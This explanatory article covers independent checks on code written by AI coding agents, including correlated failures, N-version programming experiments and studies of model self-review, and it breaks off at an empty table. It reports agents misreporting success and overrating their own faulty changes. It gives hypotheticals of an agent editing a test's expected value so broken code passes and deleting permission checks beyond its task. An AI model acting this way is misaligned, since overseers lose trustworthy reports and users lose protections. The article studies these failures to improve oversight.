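# Independent checks on AI-written code: tests, diffs, schemas and query inspection

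## What counts as a check, and four faults to try it on

A coding agent is a language model that writes and changes software by using tools such as a file editor and a terminal. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output and reports when it has finished. The person then has to decide whether to accept the work, often without reading all of it, because an agent can write code faster than a person can read it closely. That decision rests on checks. A check is any procedure that examines the agent's work and returns pass or fail, and it may be carried out by a program, a model or a person. Microsoft (2026), in guidance on verifying the output of AI agents, lists who performs the check as one question and what the check actually proves as another, more awkward one.

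Four common kinds of check examine different things. A behavioural test runs the software and checks what it does, regardless of how the code is written. A diff shows what changed between two versions of code, data or output, and a reviewer uses it to judge the change. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and constraints that data must satisfy, and a validator checks the data against it. Query inspection examines the request the software sent to a database and the rows that came back.

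Any of the four checks may or may not be independent of the agent. The principle is to verify a result with a mechanism other than the one that produced it. *Never verify a result with the tool that produced it* (2026), an essay on programming with AI assistants, illustrates this with a parsing bug. The author's export program used its own code to read the block of metadata at the top of a text file, and lists of tags came out mangled. Adding log messages inside that code would have shown the same wrong behaviour in more detail. The author instead ran the same file through an unrelated open-source parser and compared the two outputs. The second parser read the tags properly, which showed that the fault was in the custom code and not in the file. Agreement would also have been informative, because the two parsers shared no code.

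Safety-critical engineering used independent checks long before coding agents existed. *IV&V Surveillance*, a NASA handbook page on independent verification and validation, reproduces a NASA standard that calls for analysts who took no part in developing the system and who form their own understanding of the problem. The second condition is harder to meet when an agent writes the code. A reviewer who adopts the agent's reading of the task isn't independent, and will tend to approve code that correctly implements a wrong reading.

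### Terms

A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes on some input. Code often contains a fault without failing. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something makes it take effect, and a program can run for months with a dormant fault in it.

A specification is a statement of what the code should do, without reference to how the code was written. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that did not adequately describe what people needed. A check that compares code with a written request can find only the first kind of failure.

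Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever determines the right result. William Howden wrote in 1981 that testing requires an "external mechanism" for this, which could be a table, a value worked out by hand, a simulation or an informal description of requirements. Michael Bolton quotes the passage in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* and objects that oracles can be wrong too. A reference document may be out of date, and a program that checks another program may have bugs. Howden's requirement that the oracle be external still holds, and it is the most important part of his description when the author of the code also writes the tests.

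Checks make mistakes in two directions. A false pass is a faulty piece of work that a check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct piece of work that a check rejects. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, state the same distinction formally. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle *D* accepts a behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that the behaviour really is right. Then

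- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that it never gives a false pass;
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it never gives a false alarm.

A check can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but oracles cannot in general be both, as Barr and colleagues note, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to *G*. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives a practical reason, which he takes from the tester Doug Hoffman. No one can write down everything that should be true of a computer after a test. If a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4, something in it is broken, but a check that compares only the output will pass it, because a check covers only what its designer chose to examine.

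### A revenue report and its four faults

Suppose an online shop in New York asks a coding agent for a report of net revenue per customer per month. Months begin and end in New York time, refunds count against the month of the original order, and the output is JSON, a plain-text format for exchanging structured data between programs. One customer has two orders.

| Order | Amount | Time in New York | Time in UTC | Refunds |
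|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 10 and 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 31 March 2026, 20:30 | 1 April 2026, 00:30 | none |

Many servers run on UTC, a reference time that is four hours ahead of New York at the end of March. The correct figure for March is (100 − 10 − 5) + 50 = 135. Anyone can calculate it by hand from the order book without seeing the agent's code.

Now take four faults, each considered alone, with the rest of the work correct.

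Fault A is in the database query. Orders and refunds sit in separate tables, and the agent joins them, which means matching each order with its refunds:

```sql
SELECT o.customer_id,
       date_trunc('month',
         o.placed_at AT TIME ZONE 'America/New_York') AS month,
       SUM(o.amount) - COALESCE(SUM(r.amount), 0) AS net
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
GROUP BY 1, 2;
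```

A join returns one row for every match. Order 1 has two refunds, so the order and its amount of 100 both appear twice.

| Order | Order amount | Refund amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | (none) |

The query sums the columns and returns 250 − 15 = 235. The refund total of 15 is correct, but the revenue total of 250 is wrong. The fault doesn't affect orders with one refund or none, which in most shops is nearly all of them. A correct query would total the refunds for each order before joining.

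In fault B, the agent leaves out the conversion to New York time, so the database, which runs on UTC, starts each month at midnight UTC. Order 2 is then counted in April, and the report shows 85 for March and 50 for April. The total is unchanged, but some of the money is in the wrong month. The fault affects only orders from the last few hours of a month, starting at 20:00 New York time in summer and 19:00 in winter.

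With fault C, the report calculates the right value but returns it in the wrong type. The shop and the programs that read the report had agreed on the number `135`, but the report returns `"135"`, which JSON treats as text because of the quotation marks. A person reading the output would hardly notice, but a JavaScript program that added 50 to it would get `"13550"`.

In Fault D, the agent edits a file that other parts of the shop's software also use while working on the report, and deletes the lines that confirm that a signed-in user may see a given customer's data. The March revenue figure is still 135. The request for a revenue report did not mention permissions, because people rarely think to write down that existing protections should stay in place. The fault is therefore an example of the gap that Avižienis and colleagues describe between a specification and what people needed.

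### Asking the agent

The easiest way to look for such faults is to ask the agent whether its code is right. Rereading the code can catch a careless mistake, but a misunderstanding tends to go unnoticed because the agent still has it when it rereads. If the agent took "month" to mean a month in UTC when it wrote the query, it will probably take it that way again, and the code will look right because it matches that reading.

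Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such self-assessment in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. For each finished change, they gave a second agent, built on the same model, read-only access to the code and asked it to estimate the probability that the change solved the task.

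| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' ratings barely separated successful changes from failed ones, so a team could not make up for the overconfidence simply by raising its bar for acceptance. In a random pair of one successful and one failed change, the successful one had the higher rating 58% of the time for GPT, 51% for Gemini and 55% for Claude, where chance would give 50%. In one case, a model with access to the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success before any change was written. It identified the likely problem as an exact setting name in the Chromium browser that it could not look up. After reading a plausible-looking change that in fact failed, it raised its estimate to 82%.

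The wording of the question makes some difference. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to find bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed changes that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT this was a general lowering of marks, about equal for good and bad changes, so it carried no new information about which was which. For Gemini and Claude the marks fell further on the bad changes, though with 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes for one model, the difference could be chance. These models have successors, and the size of the gap may have changed with them. The essay on verification claims that asking the same model "settles nothing", which is slightly too strong for these results, but a team that accepted work on this basis would have taken in a great deal that was broken. (A different model brings a different history to the code, and how much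 that helps depends on what the two have in common.)

The trouble may come partly from the feedback that agents get while they work. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents carried out tasks in a company's business-management software, and they almost always reported success, whether the outcome was good, mediocre or wrong. A bad import or a misspelt field name raised an exception, which the agent could see and fix, but a breach of company policy raised none. The queries in faults A and B also run without an exception, and both return a believable amount of money.

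### The agent's own test

A test seems to be a better check than a question because it runs the software. Suppose the agent finishes the report and then writes a test that creates a customer with one order of 100 at noon on 10 March and one refund of 10. The test runs the report on a machine set to UTC and expects 90 for March.

The test passes under fault A because one order with one refund produces one row, so nothing repeats and 100 − 10 is 90. It also passes under fault B, because noon on 10 March falls in March in both UTC and New York time. Moving the order to the end of the month would not necessarily help. If the agent writes "31 March, 20:30" without a time zone, the machine treats it as 20:30 UTC, and the faulty code assigns the order to March, which matches the test's expected result. To expose the fault, the test would have to specify the order's time in New York time, and an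 agent that was thinking of New York time would probably have written the query correctly.

This false pass comes from the test's input, not its oracle, since the expected value of 90 is right. An agent that assumes one refund per order writes a join that works for one refund, then makes up an example with one refund in it. Running the software on that example doesn't make the test independent of the code, because both rest on the same wrong assumption.

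Christopher Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, describes a similar problem in a working application. Agents wrote most of his concert app and more than 150 browser tests for it, and the tests passed while features were broken. A button for watching a livestream worked during the day but vanished every evening because the code used UTC dates, so it classed that night's show as the previous day's. The agent's test checked for the button in the daytime. Another test confirmed that users could press a button to say they were attending a show, but it did not check whether the announcement reached their friends, and for some shows it did not. He attributes these gaps to the agent writing tests for what it has just built, which may differ from what users do. This is one developer's account, and he does not say how many faults the same tests caught.

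An agent can also copy the answer from the code. It might run the faulty query on the customer with two orders, get 235, and write 235 into the test as the expected value. Nothing external, in Howden's sense, then checks the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such tests "fault-enforcing" because they pass on the faulty code and fail once someone has fixed it. A developer who repairs the join will see a previously passing test fail, and may well conclude that the repair was the mistake.

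## Measuring whether two systems fail together

The agent's own test of the revenue report accepted faults A and B because the test and the query rested on the same assumptions. One formula puts a number on that kind of overlap. Suppose a team gives the same faulty pieces of work to two checks, and the first accepts a share *p* of them and the second a share *q*. The share that both accept is

*P*(both miss) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*))

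where *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If the misses were independent, both checks would accept a share *pq*. Correlation is the excess over *pq*, divided by the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

For two checks that each miss 10% of faulty work, the square root comes to 0.09.

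| Correlation *ρ* | Both miss | Second misses, when the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A team that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 1% of faulty work to get past both checks, but at *ρ* = 0.5 the actual share would be 5.5%. If the checks miss entirely different things, the share is zero and the team's estimate is one percentage point too high, which is the most it can overestimate. If they miss the same things, the estimate is nine points too low.

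### The conditional miss rate

The last column of the table matters most when one of the two systems is the agent. A team then wants to know the check's conditional miss rate, which is how often the check accepts the faults this agent makes. That rate can be very different from the check's miss rate on faults in general, such as faults that someone plants in the code to test the check.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an early experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, in which programmers wrote three versions of a reactor-shutdown program. They made 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. The checks up to that point had therefore missed 10 of the 12 specification faults (83%) and 8 of the 92 others (9%). The overall miss rate of 17% was far below the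 rate for specification faults and about twice the rate for the others. A coding agent that runs its own tests before handing over its work probably leaves a similar mix of faults, because by then it has fixed most of its careless slips but not its misunderstandings.

The conditional miss rate also determines how much a pass is worth. Let *f* be the share of the agent's work that is faulty, *m* the conditional miss rate and *a* the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

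*P*(faulty, given a pass) = *fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)).

If 20 of 100 pieces of work are faulty and a check never gives a false alarm, then with *m* = 0.1 the check passes 2 faulty pieces and 80 correct ones, so 2 in 82, or 2.4%, of the passed work is faulty. With *m* = 0.7, it passes 14 faulty pieces and 80 correct ones, which raises the figure to 14.9%. A check that passes everything has *m* = 1 and leaves the figure at 20%. A test whose expected value the agent copied from its own program's output is close to *m* = 1 on the input it covers.

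The share of faults a check catches can mislead if the check also raises false alarms on correct work. If 20 of 100 pieces are faulty, a check that rejects 30% of all work at random catches 30% of the faults, but it passes 14 faulty pieces and 56 correct ones, so 20% of what it passes is still faulty. The share of faulty work before the check matters too. In the self-assessment experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of its tasks. If a check with *m* = 0.1 and no false alarms had examined those changes, 21% of the ones it passed would still have been wrong.

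Measuring *m* takes more evidence than most teams have. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that an assessor must see about 4,600 trials without a failure to have 99% confidence that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The same calculation applies to a check. If its conditional miss rate were 10%, it would catch *n* faults in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1% at *n* = 44. So a team would have to see the check catch 44 of the agent's real faults, with no misses, to have 99% confidence that the rate is under 10%. Even that sample makes the check look better than it is, because the sample excludes faults that every check and every user missed.

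### Why separate work fails together

Most of the theory of shared failures comes from N-version programming, proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention some early uses of duplicate programs. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they differed by too much. Swedish railways in the Gothenburg area turned the signals red when two programs disagreed.

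If three versions fail independently, each on a share *p* of inputs, the majority fails on 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of them. For *p* = 0.001, that is about three in a million. Common-mode failures, in which several versions go wrong on the same input, remove this benefit of voting.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such failures should be expected even from programmers who never meet. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of these people whose program would fail on *x*, so that *θ* measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two of the programs at random and run both on *x*. The choices are separate, so both programs fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

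*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

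The revenue report shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 2% of customer months include an order with two refunds, 30% of agents would get those months wrong, and every agent gets the rest right. An average program then fails on 0.6% of cases. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0036% of cases. The true figure is 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.18%, fifty times as much. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee point out that this depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread across cases.

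They also calculated how this affects majority voting, using a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible but had no data for. The average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but with the uneven difficulty it took seventeen versions to reach that rate. Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, a majority of three programs fails 64.8% of the time, and adding versions pushes that rate towards 100%.

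All this assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate is then

*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*_A]E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, and each method fails 10% of the time overall.

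| Failure rates of A on inputs 1 and 2 | Failure rates of B on inputs 1 and 2 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Prediction from independence | | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The individual reliabilities are the same in both cases, and only the location of the failures differs. Littlewood and Miller's result is theoretical, but Bishop describes a small case of it from real programs. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a reactor protection system, and a later study measured how often pairs of their faults caused failures together. Some pairs never caused a joint failure, because the fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

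A check on a coding agent can be treated as a second method in this sense. Someone adding up a customer's March orders by hand may well make a mistake on a long list, but will have no difficulty with two refunds on one order. The agent's query adds up long lists correctly but gets the total wrong when an order has two refunds. A test that the agent writes straight after the query is much closer to the first row of the table.

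### The launch interceptor experiment, 1986 and 2026

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program and were told not to discuss it. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, evaluates fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, to avoid filtering out shared faults with a common set. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values each produced per input with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

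Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

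Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Version 20 actually failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so its conditional miss rate as a check on version 8 was 100%, even though it was right on 99.9% of inputs overall. On those 323 inputs, comparing the two outputs could have exposed a failure only where the wrong answers differed. The correlation *ρ* for this pair is only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs. A moderate correlation can therefore occur with a conditional miss rate as high as 100%.

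About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification called for comparisons to six significant digits, which gave different results in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees or zero, but not both. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and did not think the specification was unclear. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes most easily, which would leave the shared ones in the programs.

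Critics objected to the use of students, and Bishop has a more technical reservation about the task. Many of the fifteen conditions are true if any set of points satisfies them, so a program that misjudges one set will still give the right answer if another set makes the condition true. Unrelated mistakes in two programs therefore cause failures on the same inputs, where nothing else hides them. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise joint failures ten- or a hundredfold in this task, which is enough to explain the overall excess but not the thousandfold excess for versions 8 and 20. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and left open whether N-version programming was worthwhile.

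Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment in June 2026 with agents in place of students. They used 23 models across five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 runs. The agents received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing numbers. Forty-eight runs produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

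On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much larger share than in 1986. Shape of Code warns against concluding that agents write better code than people, since later experiments with human programmers also had lower error rates. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the tool gave limited protection against shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different tools, it was 87 of 158.

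Most of this overlap came from a single mistake in geometry. Conditions 9 and 14 depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right procedure finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same when the triangle has no obtuse angle. But for the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

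Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems wrong for the circle mistake, since the specification plainly says "contained within or on a circle", which would not mislead a careful reader with the right geometry. Their explanation does fit a smaller group of failures. The specification allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction, but with six-digit comparisons the two directions sometimes give different results, and the reference program uses only one. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other and were counted as failing.

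### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The researchers call this "the strongest evidence to date" that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

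Some arithmetic on their figures makes the benefit look smaller. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. The number of groups with at least two of those programs in them is

(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296.

Of the 11,844 failure-free groups, 10,296 had a majority of programs that never failed. In 2,925 of these, the vote had nothing to correct. In the other 7,371, it protected the user from one faulty program, which is useful when the user can't tell which program is faulty. Only the remaining 1,548 groups, 13% of the failure-free ones, relied on different programs failing in different places, which is the benefit that N-version programming promises.

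The fall in the average has a similar explanation. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures. The other 47 programs average 173 failures. Finding and discarding that one program would have achieved much of what voting did.

Voting could do little about the circle mistake. The published totals fit a pattern in which the same 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three that includes at least two of those 18 fails on all 419, because two programs with the same wrong answer outvote the third. There are 5,406 such groups. On these inputs, a single program chosen at random is wrong 37.5% of the time and a group of three is wrong 31.3% of the time, so voting removes only about a sixth of the failures. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's model for an input with a difficulty of 0.375. If the mistake had affected more than half the programs,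 voting would generally have increased the failure rate.

The programs written with Codex passed all million tests, so a team that happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing from a vote. The experiment covers one problem, with one attempt per configuration. The problem was published forty years ago, so the models may have been trained on it.

### Overlap across 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader study. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same tests as one another.

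Their statistic works on pairs. Suppose two solutions fail *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ of a problem's *T* tests. If the failures fell at random, the expected number in common would be *E* = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ/*T*. With *O* for the number actually in common, the statistic is

*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T* − *F*ᵢ)(*T* − *F*ⱼ) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))).

If two solutions each fail three tests out of ten, *E* is 0.9 and the square root is 0.7. *Z* is then 2.1/0.7 = 3 if they fail the same three tests, and about 0.1 if they have one failure in common. Because *E* depends on how many tests each solution fails, two solutions don't get a high *Z* just because they both fail many tests.

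The average *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more closely correlated on edge cases, but much of the rise could come from the number of tests alone. *Z* equals the correlation *ρ* multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, so the same positive correlation gives a higher *Z* when there are more tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, so the highest possible *Z* was 3 for ordinary tests and around 4.4 for edge cases.

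A more basic objection is that the baseline treats all tests as equally hard. If two of the ten tests are so hard that almost everyone fails them, and the other eight are easy, two solutions with nothing in common will both fail the hard two and score *Z* = 3. The paper separates ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce this problem, but difficulty still varies within each group. A high *Z* therefore can't show that two models reason alike. This hardly matters to someone who relies on a vote, since a joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause. It matters to someone choosing a second model, because a different model may find the same tests hard. For that choice, a comparison within the study is better evidence. Pairs of solutions from the same model had a higher *Z* than pairs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Hard tests affect both kinds of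 pair, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The researchers also worked out how much voting gained, as a fraction of what it would have gained if failures had been independent.

| Versions in the vote | All combinations | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The independence figure in the denominator again assumes equally hard tests, so the fractions are best used to compare ways of choosing versions. Changing the model helped most. Changing the language helped less (with three versions, the fraction was 0.37 for the same language and 0.44 for different ones), and changing the prompt barely helped. Solutions from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models with the least overlap, reached fractions of 0.59 with three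 versions and 0.69 with five. However, the most reliable pair of models, at 0.97, was slightly less reliable than GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98. Most of the models were small or already dated when the study appeared, and stronger models had less overlap with others, so the figures may be better for current systems.

Counting shared test failures can also understate how much two programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the partly correct solutions by hand. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 solutions showed 16 different patterns of failure, so they looked diverse. Most of them made the same mistake of working from totals, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

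## What a check can share with the agent, and what a second model changes

Besides counting shared failures, a team choosing a check can examine what the check has in common with the agent, because the team knows who or what wrote the check, what information went into it and where it runs. Anything the two share can let one misunderstanding affect both. The revenue report gives examples of six such things.

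| Shared by agent and check | Example |
|---|---|
| The conversation | Early in a session the agent notes that each order has one refund. When it reviews the query later in the same session, it treats that as settled. |
| The reading of the request | A second agent receives the first agent's summary, "group revenue by UTC month", instead of the shop's own request, and approves fault B. |
| The code as the only evidence | A reviewer sees the query but nothing that gives the shop's time zone, so a query in UTC looks fine. |
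| The model and its training data | Two separate sessions of one model both assume that a month means a month in UTC. |
| The test data and environment | The test database has no order with two refunds, and the test machine runs on UTC. |
| The power to edit the check | A test expects 135 and the report returns 235, so the agent changes the test to expect 235. |

A check can share the agent's conversation, its training data or its interpretation of the request, and removing one of these does not remove the others. A new session of the same model no longer has the conversation, but it was trained on the same data. An accountant does not share the agent's training data, but will adopt its interpretation of the request if they have only the agent's summary to read.

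A team can ask whether the misunderstanding behind a fault would also make a check pass. The answer can differ between faults, even for the same check. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up the customer's March orders by hand, using a printout with times in UTC. The printout puts order 2 in April, so the bookkeeper gets 100 − 15 = 85. Comparing totals exposes fault A, which produces 235, but misses fault B, which also produces 85. The check is independent of the agent's assumption about refunds but shares its assumption about time zones, so the bookkeeper would also wrongly flag a correct report, which would show 135.

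Asking the question takes minutes, while measuring a conditional miss rate requires dozens of real faults. But somebody has to think of the misunderstanding first.

### The same model in a new session

Of the things a check can share with the agent, the conversation is the easiest to remove, and some evidence suggests that removing it helps. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten models rated code changes as more correct and less risky when they had written them. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the change appeared in the model's own previous turn.

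A new session doesn't change what the model finds plausible. When a model in *Coding Triangle* (2025) judged test cases it had generated itself, most of its mistakes were accepting wrong ones. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that a model's apparent favouritism towards its own work can be a preference that other companies' models share. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the preference was for code with documentation, and once the researchers had normalised the code, no significant self-preference remained. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that many earlier studies could not separate self-preference from quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. A team that switches to another company's model to escape favouritism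 may therefore get a reviewer that favours well-documented code just as much.

### How often different models are wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

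In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. Two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong, and on about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points, so changing supplier may bring less variety than a buyer expects, or almost none. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

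Some of this agreement may have little to do with how models reason. Accurate models get only the harder questions wrong, and those may have one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is mistaken, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as agreeing on an error. Code also differs from these questions because a program can be wrong in far more than three ways. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend on programming problems, where stronger models had less overlap with others, but they compared lists of failed tests, not wrong answers. Neither study settles whether better coding agents share more of their misunderstandings. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) does give some sign of common habits in code. It found that the errors in model-written programs were tightly clustered, while those in human-written programs were spread out.

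Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Graders did overrate models less accurate than themselves, and did so more when the grader and the model it graded came from the same company.

### Does a second model find more?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this directly on review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each of the 30, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers.

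One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. Using a different model for the second review appears to add 14 percentage points.

The two reviewers tended to miss the same errors, though. Both missed the same 43% of the errors, compared with the 36% expected if their misses had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of about 0.3 in the formula for joint misses. Of the 94 errors that Claude missed, GPT-5.4 also missed 65.

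The gain may also come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. The three runs of the fresh Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the best Claude review could only be paired with a much weaker one. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artefacts where all sessions succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant.

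The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Song reports. The paper has one author, and the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. Song excluded one run of another Claude condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The program that matched findings to errors could credit a reviewer who named the right line but made the wrong complaint. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered Claude's count because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English. On the Python modules alone, the fresh Claude review had a better combined score for precision and coverage (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 (37.2%). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors there but also made more complaints that matched no error.

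*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of writer and reviewer for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool. The models worked on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
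|---|---|---|---|---|---|
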